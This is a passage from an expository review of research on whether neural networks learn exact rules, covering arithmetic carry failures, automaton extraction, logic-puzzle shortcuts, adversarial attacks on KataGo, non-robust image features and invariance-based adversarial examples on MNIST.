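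Price and colleagues then tested sums with long carries, such as 9999 + 1, where each column passes a 1 to the next. Networks trained on binary numbers typically failed when a carry had to run through more than 20 columns. Most of those trained on decimal numbers became unreliable after about 6. The probability that a carry in random numbers runs through k columns is about 2⁻ᵏ in binary and 10⁻ᵏ in decimal. Both limits are near the length that a carry reaches once in a million times, so the networks had learned to carry about as far as random examples required.

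Including sums with long carries in the training data did not solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, which limited carries to 20 columns, and the resulting network usually handled carries of that length but not of 30. A favorable random seed helped more. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder 1,121 times with different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. That length was between 7 and 9 columns for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for 5.5%, with a maximum of 112. By their rough extrapolation, finding a network that could carry through 1,000 columns would take about 200 million training runs.

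The networks failed less predictably on multiplication. A network could answer 2 × 2 correctly but get it wrong when each 2 had 99 leading zeros, even though it made errors on fewer than 1% of random 100-digit pairs. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded this way. Networks trained with different seeds failed on different pairs, so averaging several networks would remove these errors, but all of them failed on long carries.

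A robustness test that changes a few digits could easily miss such failures. A carry passes through a decimal column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. Creating a carry through 30 columns of a random sum therefore takes about 27 changes. A network that can carry through only 33 columns might still answer almost every random sum correctly after any ten changes, even though it has not learned to add. Price and colleagues found the failures because they knew which sums are hard, and those sums are not close to random ones.

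Later versions of the Neural GPU did better on random inputs. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) reported less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. But the networks with the carrying problem also had less than 1% error on random inputs, so this result alone doesn't show that the problem has gone.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) tested more systematically for failures of this kind. They trained small networks on step-by-step records of a program doing arithmetic on a grid. The records showed what the program read and wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. The training numbers had at most three digits for addition and five for multiplication. The best networks added 5,000-digit numbers and multiplied 1,000-digit numbers without error in tests that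 included every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit. Adding two numbers each made of 5,000 nines took over 50 million consecutive correct steps.

Even these tests miss some kinds of input. For example, no repeated-digit pair resembles 999…9 + 1, in which a single carry runs through columns that add up to 9. Papazov and colleagues also showed why passing a finite test isn't enough, by building faulty addition and multiplication programs that match the correct ones on every input of the lengths used in training but stop too early on some longer ones. The faulty adder needs only 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct one. They also proved that no general procedure can take any two programs of this kind and compute a length such that agreement up to that length guarantees agreement on all inputs.

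The researchers therefore used proofs to establish exactness. They extracted a small finite-state machine from each of several trained networks and proved that the machine carries out the target algorithm for inputs of every length. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers checked them. The proofs cover only the extracted machines. Applying them to the networks requires assuming that each network's internal states keep following its machine on untested inputs, which the experiments support but do not prove.

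### Formal languages

Researchers can also search for the rule that a network has learned and compare it with the true one. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this for recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, updating an internal state. Each network was trained to classify strings by whether they belonged to a language with exact rules, such as the set of strings with balanced parentheses.

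Their method builds two models of the network. A learning algorithm builds the first from the network's outputs on chosen strings. This model is a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states and accepts or rejects each string. The method builds the second model by grouping the network's internal states into clusters. If the two models classify a string differently, the method checks the network's output on that string to see which model is wrong, then corrects that model. This process finds strings that random sampling would be unlikely to produce.

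One network trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The search found within seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while 400 seconds of random sampling found no such error. A network trained on balanced parentheses classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the search found an unbalanced string that it accepted, an error that random sampling again missed. Weiss and colleagues report that such failures were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores on large test sets.

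The search found no errors in some other networks. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over the symbols 0 and 1, and the method recovered the correct grammar from every network in under two seconds. It also recovered the exact target in 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages. Recovering the correct automaton is much stronger evidence that a network has learned the rule than a high test score, because an automaton gives an answer for strings of every length, and an incorrect network would have to match the correct automaton wherever the search compared them.

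Extracting the correct grammar from a network does not prove that the network follows it exactly. One of the seven Tomita networks was 99.94% accurate on the validation strings, so it must have been wrong on a few of them. The method still accepted the correct grammar as a description of that network. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between their two models does not guarantee that either matches the network exactly.

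### Logical deduction and a one-bit memory

Sometimes choosing random examples in a different way is enough to expose the surface approximation, without any search. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained the language model BERT on small logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts, such as "Alice is happy", and some rules, such as "if happy and smart, then kind". The network must decide whether a given statement follows from them. The oracle is a short program that keeps applying the rules until nothing new follows.

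BERT is large enough to represent the true rule. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that each layer applies the puzzle's rules once, and this version solved every puzzle. To see whether training would find such a solution, they generated puzzles in two ways. In the first, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements followed. In the second, they decided at random which statements would be true and then picked facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce every puzzle in the domain, but with different probabilities. The table shows BERT's accuracy by depth, which is roughly the number of successive deductions a puzzle requires.

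| Puzzles used for training | Puzzles used for testing | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Truth values first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Truth values first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| Truth values first | Truth values first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The true rule is the same for both kinds of puzzle, so a network that had learned it would do equally well on both. A network trained on a mixture of the two scored well on that mixture. But when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the second method so that statements could have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%.

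Zhang and colleagues explain the failures by statistical patterns that are hard to keep out of logic puzzles. For example, adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more likely to follow when a puzzle has more rules. A network can therefore do better than chance by counting rules. They removed most of this pattern from one dataset, but they argue that there are countless others and that removing them all at once would take too much computation.

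A robustness test could detect rule-counting by adding or removing rules irrelevant to the statement, since this changes the number of rules but not the correct answer. Passing that test would still be evidence only against shortcuts that such changes affect.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses a task with an even simpler true rule, the flip-flop task. The input is a series of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After a "read", the network must give the bit that followed the most recent "write", so it only has to remember one bit. Liu and colleagues found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were almost always right on typical sequences but made occasional errors on unusual ones, for instance when the last "write" was a long way back. A small recurrent network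 learned the task without such errors.

Training the transformers on more of the unusual sequences greatly reduced the errors. A robustness test for this task would have to add instructions, because flipping the ignored bits cannot lengthen the gap since the last "write".

### Go programs

Go, a much harder task, is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones. Its rules determine exactly which moves are legal, when stones are captured and who has won, but nobody can compute the best move in every position. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any person, so it might be expected to recognize when a large group is about to be captured.

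In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, but it lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. A strong human player learned the strategy and beat KataGo without help from a computer.

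An earlier attack by the same team showed why the choice of oracle matters. It led KataGo to pass when human players would have judged it well ahead, but KataGo lost under the computer scoring rules the researchers used. Some Go players therefore did not accept this as a real failure. The ring capture is harder to dispute because the stones come off the board under any version of the rules.

KataGo's developers then added positions based on the ring attack to its training, which made it much better at resisting the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against this defence and two others. One of the others repeatedly trained KataGo against newly trained attackers, and the other replaced its usual network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new attackers won most of their games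 against each of the three.

The repaired program had been trained against the original attack, so surviving that attack was weak evidence that it could recognise when a ring was in danger. The new attackers were a better test because they could search for any remaining weaknesses. Most of the reliable attacks they found were new versions of the ring strategy, which suggests that the defended programs had learned to handle some endangered rings without learning to recognise them in general.

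## What brittle and robust image classifiers have learned

The networks that failed on long carries and ring captures had learned only part of the rule. Photographs have no formula or rulebook for labeling them, so researchers have tried to find out which patterns a network relies on. A brittle network may have overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in its training set that do not recur in new pictures. Or it may rely on non-robust features, which predict the labels of new pictures even though a tiny change to a picture can make them indicate the wrong label.

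### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that non-robust features cause much of the brittleness. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after the worst allowed change to every image:

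E [ min over δ ∈ S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, because both reduce the error.

To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and use projected gradient descent to find a small change that makes the network give that class. The L2 length of the change is at most 0.5, or about 2/255 per colour value if it is spread evenly.
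3. Relabel the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on untouched images with their original labels.

Almost every picture in the new training set looks mislabeled to a person. Yet the new network did far better than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The table shows its accuracy on untouched test images and the results for Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog and bird.

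| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With fixed targets, each image gets the label of the next class on the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every bird "cat". A network that learned the visible animals from these data would label a new picture of a cat "deer", and its accuracy on the original labels would be close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the faint patterns that the search added.

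Those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs. If the search had exploited only quirks of the first network, learning to associate those quirks with the new labels would not have helped the second network classify untouched pictures. So the change that pushes a bird towards "cat" contains something that real pictures of cats also contain. A network can be brittle because it has learned such patterns, so brittleness alone does not show that it has overfitted.

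This also helps explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the second network often gives the same wrong class, which would be surprising if every network had its own accidental faults. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed targets. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures.

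### Leaks, copies and bugs

The altered pictures might also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the search can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them. But the search raises it in pictures relabelled "cat" and lowers it in pictures relabelled "dog", and a new network can learn from this slight correlation.

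Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on ten features from a robust linear model. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. Goh compares this with 88%, but that is the figure for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. The leakage could be larger, since a deep robust network might supply better features than a linear model.

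With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance. In the two-class example, the feature of a dog relabelled "cat" rises only from −1 to −0.9, so it still indicates "dog". Goh therefore considers the result with fixed targets more secure, and finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of its accuracy.

A second objection, raised by Wallace (2019) in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another by training on its answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the new network cannot simply be recovering the old one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different designs. They agree that the new network copies the old one's features, but copying would produce accurate answers on untouched photographs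 only if those features predicted those photographs' labels.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He designed an attack to fool one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the correct answer. With changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images. Only 0.8% of the altered images made a newly trained network give the target class, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack method.

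Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, labelling each image as the class after its true one in the list. A network trained on the usual adversarial examples classified 23.7% of untouched images correctly. A network trained on his examples classified 2.5% correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class, as it would if it had learned from the visible objects.

Nakkiran also built a task that contains no non-robust features. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its answer on almost every test picture. The network was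 robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, so in this case the brittleness did come from overfitting.

Engstrom and colleagues accept Nakkiran's examples and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that removing the bugs would not make a network robust as long as it still relied on non-robust features.

The formal definition of these features is a weaker part of the argument. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) describes one that meets the definition by combining a useful robust feature with a non-robust one that predicts nothing. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. But a combination like Goh's could not produce the 43.7%, because its useful part would still indicate the original class in the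 relabelled pictures. The experiment is therefore better evidence than one might expect from the definition.

### How common each kind is

Most researchers accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist, so it matters how often an attack finds each one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated this by showing each adversarial example to four other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. They measured how much the four networks' average output changed between the original picture and the altered one, then divided that change by the typical difference between unaltered pictures of the two classes involved.

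A result near 1 means the change altered a pattern that the other networks also use. A result near 0 means the change exploits a blind spot of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. The table shows what share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks gave a result below 0.1.

| Largest change per colour value | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
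|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Very small changes to an ordinary network's input mostly exploit bugs. At the usual limit of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on it instead alters patterns that the other networks share. The adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 61.6% at that limit. More than a third of the successful attacks on it still exploit bugs, so its failures are a mixture of both kinds.

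Adversarial training also made the shared patterns harder to alter. The smallest change that altered them averaged about 3/255 for an ordinary network and 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. These figures depend on the assumption that networks with different starting weights learn the same predictive patterns. If only one of the networks had found a real pattern, this method would count an attack on that pattern as a bug.

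The two kinds of adversarial example also differ in how often they keep their target label after the shifts, flips and slight colour changes that researchers apply to pictures during training. When Crawford and colleagues altered ordinary adversarial examples in these ways, 95.1% kept the target label. Only 3.9% of examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. In the team's own version of the relabelling experiment, accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 images was 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, so the original result holds up, though accuracy with fixed targets is lower than before.

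### Datasets built from one network's features

If non-robust features cause brittleness, then removing them from the training pictures should make an ordinary network robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried to do this with the help of an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to x. In symbols, they searched for the picture x′ that minimises

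‖ g(x′) − g(x) ‖

where g is the output of that layer. The new picture received the label of x. Since the starting picture was chosen at random, anything left over from it should have no connection with the label. They called the result the robust dataset, and made a non-robust dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Unaltered images | L2 change up to 0.25 | L2 change up to 0.5 |
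|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset gave a network that was much more robust than usual, so the training data affect robustness. But the network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and later tests found a larger gap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack, which is more reliable than projected gradient descent alone. One network trained on a robust dataset scored 12.4% when each colour value could change by up to 4/255. In Crawford and colleagues' version, the score was 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network scored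 61.6%.

Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on the robust dataset had gone back to using non-robust features. When they built another dataset from this network's last hidden layer, the pictures looked more like the non-robust dataset than the robust one. They explain that robust features contain non-robust ones, so a network can learn non-robust features from pictures designed to show robust ones.

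Li and colleagues also question whether non-robust features are useful beyond learning from labelled pictures. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark added to every training picture of one class. The mark predicts the label perfectly, although it has nothing to do with the object. They tested whether the same features would also help with learning tasks that use no labels. They trained networks to match two altered versions of the same picture, to fill in missing patches, or to remove noise, and then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned.

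On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust dataset reached at least 79% of the accuracy of networks trained on natural images. Networks trained on the non-robust dataset reached only 31% of that accuracy in the worst case. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs that learned from labels, but poorly between networks that learned in different ways.

These results are consistent with the relabelling experiment, because a pattern that helps only when labels are available can still predict those labels. But they suggest that non-robust features carry less information about the contents of a picture than visible features do. An ordinary network seems to have learned regularities that suit one task, whereas a person would use the same features of a cat to recognise it, draw it or fill in a missing ear.

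### Gradients and pictures that people can recognise

Robust networks seem to rely on patterns that make more sense to people. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the network's error. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing except scaling and clipping extreme values.

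Tsipras and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples with much larger changes than the search had made during training. An ordinary network's adversarial example still looked like a noisy version of the original, while a robust network's often looked to people like a picture of another class. Following the robust network's gradient had produced a meaningful change, which is also some evidence that its robustness did not come from gradient masking.

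*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports a similar difference in the networks' internal representations, the lists of numbers in their hidden layers. One can try to invert a representation by adjusting a picture's pixels until the network represents it the same way as a target picture. With a robust network, the resulting picture roughly matches the target, including its main visible features. With an ordinary network, two pictures can have almost the same representation and look nothing alike. In the non-robust dataset, for example, the pictures tend to resemble the ones the search started from.

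Sensible-looking pictures of a robust network's gradient are limited evidence that the network is closer to the human concept. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, notes that claims about the human-likeness of robust networks rest mostly on such pictures. A sensible picture shows that the network responds to something visible, which might be the animal or the grass around it.

Readable gradients may also result directly from the training method. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple problem in which each class is a cloud of points with a bell-shaped distribution. Ordinary training finds the correct centre and spread of each cloud. Adversarial training finds the correct centres but overestimates the spread, which makes the classifier rely less on directions in which a small step can move a point from one class to the other. In the worst case over possible positions of the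 centres, the robust classifier's gradient lines up better with the line connecting them. So in this problem, the classifier with the more interpretable gradient describes the data less accurately.

### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training can make networks less accurate on unaltered pictures, which suggests that it doesn't bring them closer to the true rule in every respect. Tsipras and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy with the full training sets, though it could improve accuracy when training data were scarce, especially on MNIST. Ilyas and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%. In the more recent networks of Crawford and colleagues, trained against changes of up to 8/255, accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 87.8%.

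Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on some tasks, a classifier can't become robust without losing accuracy on unperturbed inputs. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time. But if an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, the mean becomes −0.03y, and the same classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

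No classifier can avoid this conflict. If its ordinary accuracy is 1 − δ and the strong feature is right with probability p, its robust accuracy against such an attack is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 99% can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. More data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

The theorem does not show that the same limit applies to photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which ordinary training produces an accurate but brittle classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and robust. People recognise most photographs and are not fooled by small pixel changes, so a classifier much better than today's robust networks presumably exists. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that some networks beat people on certain benchmarks, possibly by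 using brittle patterns that people ignore.

### Shape and texture

People usually recognise an object by its shape, so a network that has learned the human concept should rely more on shape than on texture. Small pixel changes can disrupt a faint texture while leaving an object's outline almost intact, so adversarial training should encourage a network to rely on shape. But small changes can't disrupt every texture. A zebra's black and white stripes differ by far more than 8/255, so a network could recognise zebras by their stripes alone and still be robust.

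*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that networks with more human-like representations are not always more robust. Scores on some individual benchmarks correlated strongly with robust accuracy, particularly those that measure whether a network prefers texture to shape. This correlation does not establish that robust training caused the preference.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the influence in the other direction, in an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Networks trained on a version of ImageNet without its usual texture information were more robust to some kinds of image corruption, such as noise. This suggests that learning shape can help with this kind of robustness. Neither result settles whether training against small adversarial changes makes a network learn shape.

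### The dataset's patterns and the human concept

For photographs, "the true rule" could mean either the rule that best predicts the labels of new pictures from the same source or the concept that people apply. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary test pictures, because both agree with nearly all the labels. They can differ on a picture of a cat with the faint pattern of a deer added. People would still call it a cat, but statistics gathered from ordinary photographs do not determine its correct label, because such a picture would almost never occur among them.

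If the panel is the oracle, a network that answers "deer" has learned a surface approximation, even if the pattern it uses helps it classify millions of new photographs correctly. The network in the black and white squares example failed differently, because it had memorised wrong labels. The brittle CIFAR-10 network has learned a real pattern in photographs, but that pattern isn't what people mean by "cat" or "deer".

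In other tasks, the correct label may depend on details that people cannot see. Suppose a network has to identify which camera took a photograph from the faint noise that the camera's sensor leaves in every picture. People cannot see this noise, and a tiny change to the pixels could hide it. A network trained to ignore such changes would have to ignore the only evidence that identifies the camera, so it would be more robust but less accurate. The strong and weak features described by Tsipras and colleagues show the same tradeoff.

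Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because people choose which changes to an image should not affect its classification. This choice is sensible for recognising objects, since small pixel changes do not turn a cat into a deer. A network that withstands such changes has stopped relying on many faint patterns that people cannot see, but it may still use a visible shortcut, such as the sofa behind the cat.

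## Image classifiers that are robust and still wrong

A network that recognizes cats by the sofa behind them can pass the usual robustness test. A network can also pass if it still answers "3" after an allowed change has turned a handwritten 3 into a 5. An input like this, where the correct answer changes but the network's doesn't, is called an invariance-based adversarial example. The majority rule on 11-bit strings had 100% robust accuracy because it got such examples wrong.

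*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term. It showed different ImageNet pictures that all made an ordinary network give exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes, so a network can be too insensitive to differences between images without any robust training. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) claimed that training against small changes makes classifiers more vulnerable to these examples.

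### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this claim in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using human judgments as the correct labels. They used MNIST because it was the only vision task at the time on which networks could withstand substantial changes to an image. They also limited the size of their own changes. Without a limit, the attack would be trivial because any ordinary digit that a network misreads as an 8 would count as an invariance-based example for every 8.

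They wrote two programs to alter the digits. One changes as few pixels as possible. To alter an 8, it rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other digits until it finds the closest match, say a 3. It groups the pixels that differ into clusters, copies various combinations of clusters from the 3 into the 8, and uses a network trained to generate digits to pick the most convincing result. The successful pictures differed from their originals in an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels.

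The other program picks a similar-looking digit of another class and moves each pixel towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

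| Change to the picture | Share of pictures that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| As few pixels as possible | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

Such limits are less safe than Goodfellow's comparison of norms had made them look. The closest two different digits in MNIST are .76 apart, but people also recognise digits that are not in MNIST, and some of those are much closer to the test images.

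### A certificate for wrong answers

Another team had built a network with a certified robust accuracy of at least 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 pictures that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and matched people's labels 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade pictures, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. A network that always gave the original label would have done about as well, since people had relabelled 37% of the first group and 88% of the second.

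The proof of 87% robust accuracy at 0.4 is correct, but a network with that score must be following a different rule from the one people use. Tramèr and colleagues randomly chose test images to alter by hand. A network that followed people's judgement would have changed its answer on 88% of them, so its robust accuracy at 0.4 would be at most about 12%.

Robust networks without certificates failed in the same way. In the next table, robust accuracy is measured against the original labels, and agreement with people is measured only on pictures that people relabelled. Binary-ABS is a robust design from another group.

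| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The agreement figures come from only dozens of pictures, so small differences mean little. Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is more likely to make a network change its answer too.

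Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with different limits on the change per pixel, from 0 to 0.4. The higher the limit, the more robust the network became and the less often it agreed with people about the relabelled pictures. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. The training also did harm at sizes of change where it gave little robustness. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, but it was worse than an ordinary network on pictures altered by 0.3 or more to change the digit.

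*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in its own networks. Adversarial training raised accuracy against changes of 0.3 from 0% to 88.9%, but accuracy on Tramèr and colleagues' handmade digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell by less than four points, so a general loss of accuracy is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

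The trade-off may arise partly because a network can become more robust by reacting less to everything. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced a network's usual final layer with one that picks the class whose average features are closest to the image's. The new layer's scores change less, in relative terms, when the features change. The network became more robust without adversarial training, but Wang argues that the same insensitivity makes it worse at telling similar classes apart.

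### Why a better distance is hard to find

A better measure of distance could limit the perturbation set to pictures that should have the original's label, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Their proof concerns distances that are aligned with the oracle, meaning that every picture of the same class as x is closer to x than any picture of another class.

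Finding an aligned distance and finding a perfect classifier are equivalent problems. Someone with an aligned distance can keep one labelled picture of each class and give any new picture the label of the nearest one. That label is always right, because pictures of other classes are further away. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can get an aligned distance by setting the distance between two pictures to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

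The usual norms are poor measures of whether a change alters what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. If a network labels the original photograph correctly and keeps that label under every change of this length, it will label the pineapple a goldfinch. To label both the pineapple and the noisy goldfinch correctly, a network must switch labels under some changes of this length but not others.

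The lemma concerns a distance that works for every pair of pictures. It does not rule out a norm that works only for small changes, and for most photographs a small enough pixel change surely does not change the correct label. The robust ImageNet networks discussed below were trained against L2 changes of at most 5, so the pineapple is well outside their perturbation sets.

### A wrong feature that passes the test

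A network this insensitive can still score well on new test images, partly because those images do not include the pictures it gets wrong. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an endless supply of them might never include the altered pictures.

The network must also have found what Tramèr and colleagues call an overly robust feature, one that predicts the labels and persists through changes large enough to alter the digit. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. In MNIST, this count predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel do not destroy the correlation. But nobody would define an 8 that way, and the count is presumably a poor predictor of which digits are 8s among all those people can recognise.

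They made the idea precise with an artificial task. Each input has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, and the true rule is to answer with its sign. The second feature, x₂, is also +1 or −1, and

P(x₂ = z) = (1 + 1/k) / 2

Among all the inputs the oracle can label, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the class. But people collecting a dataset tend to discard odd cases, which strengthens accidental patterns. Tramèr and colleagues represent this with a value of k just above 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the class 95.5% of the time.

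The full task also has many weak features, which make the most accurate classifier brittle, and a few wrong labels. Without these, the robust accuracy of the two simple rules depends on how far an attack may shift each feature:

| Largest shift | Sign of x₁ (the true rule) | Sign of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 0% | 95.5% |
| Above 1 | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the wrong rule passes and the true rule fails, because a shift of just over 0.5 changes the sign of x₁ and therefore the correct answer. The top row is a bigger problem for the argument from robustness, because its perturbation set is valid (no allowed change alters the correct answer) and yet the attack adds no errors to the 4.5% that the wrong rule, x₂, already makes. No limit on the shift makes the wrong rule fail while the true rule passes.

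Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the data. If the copies give x₂ random values, x₂ no longer predicts anything and the network has to use x₁. But whoever makes the copies must already know that x₂ is irrelevant, which is part of knowing the true rule.

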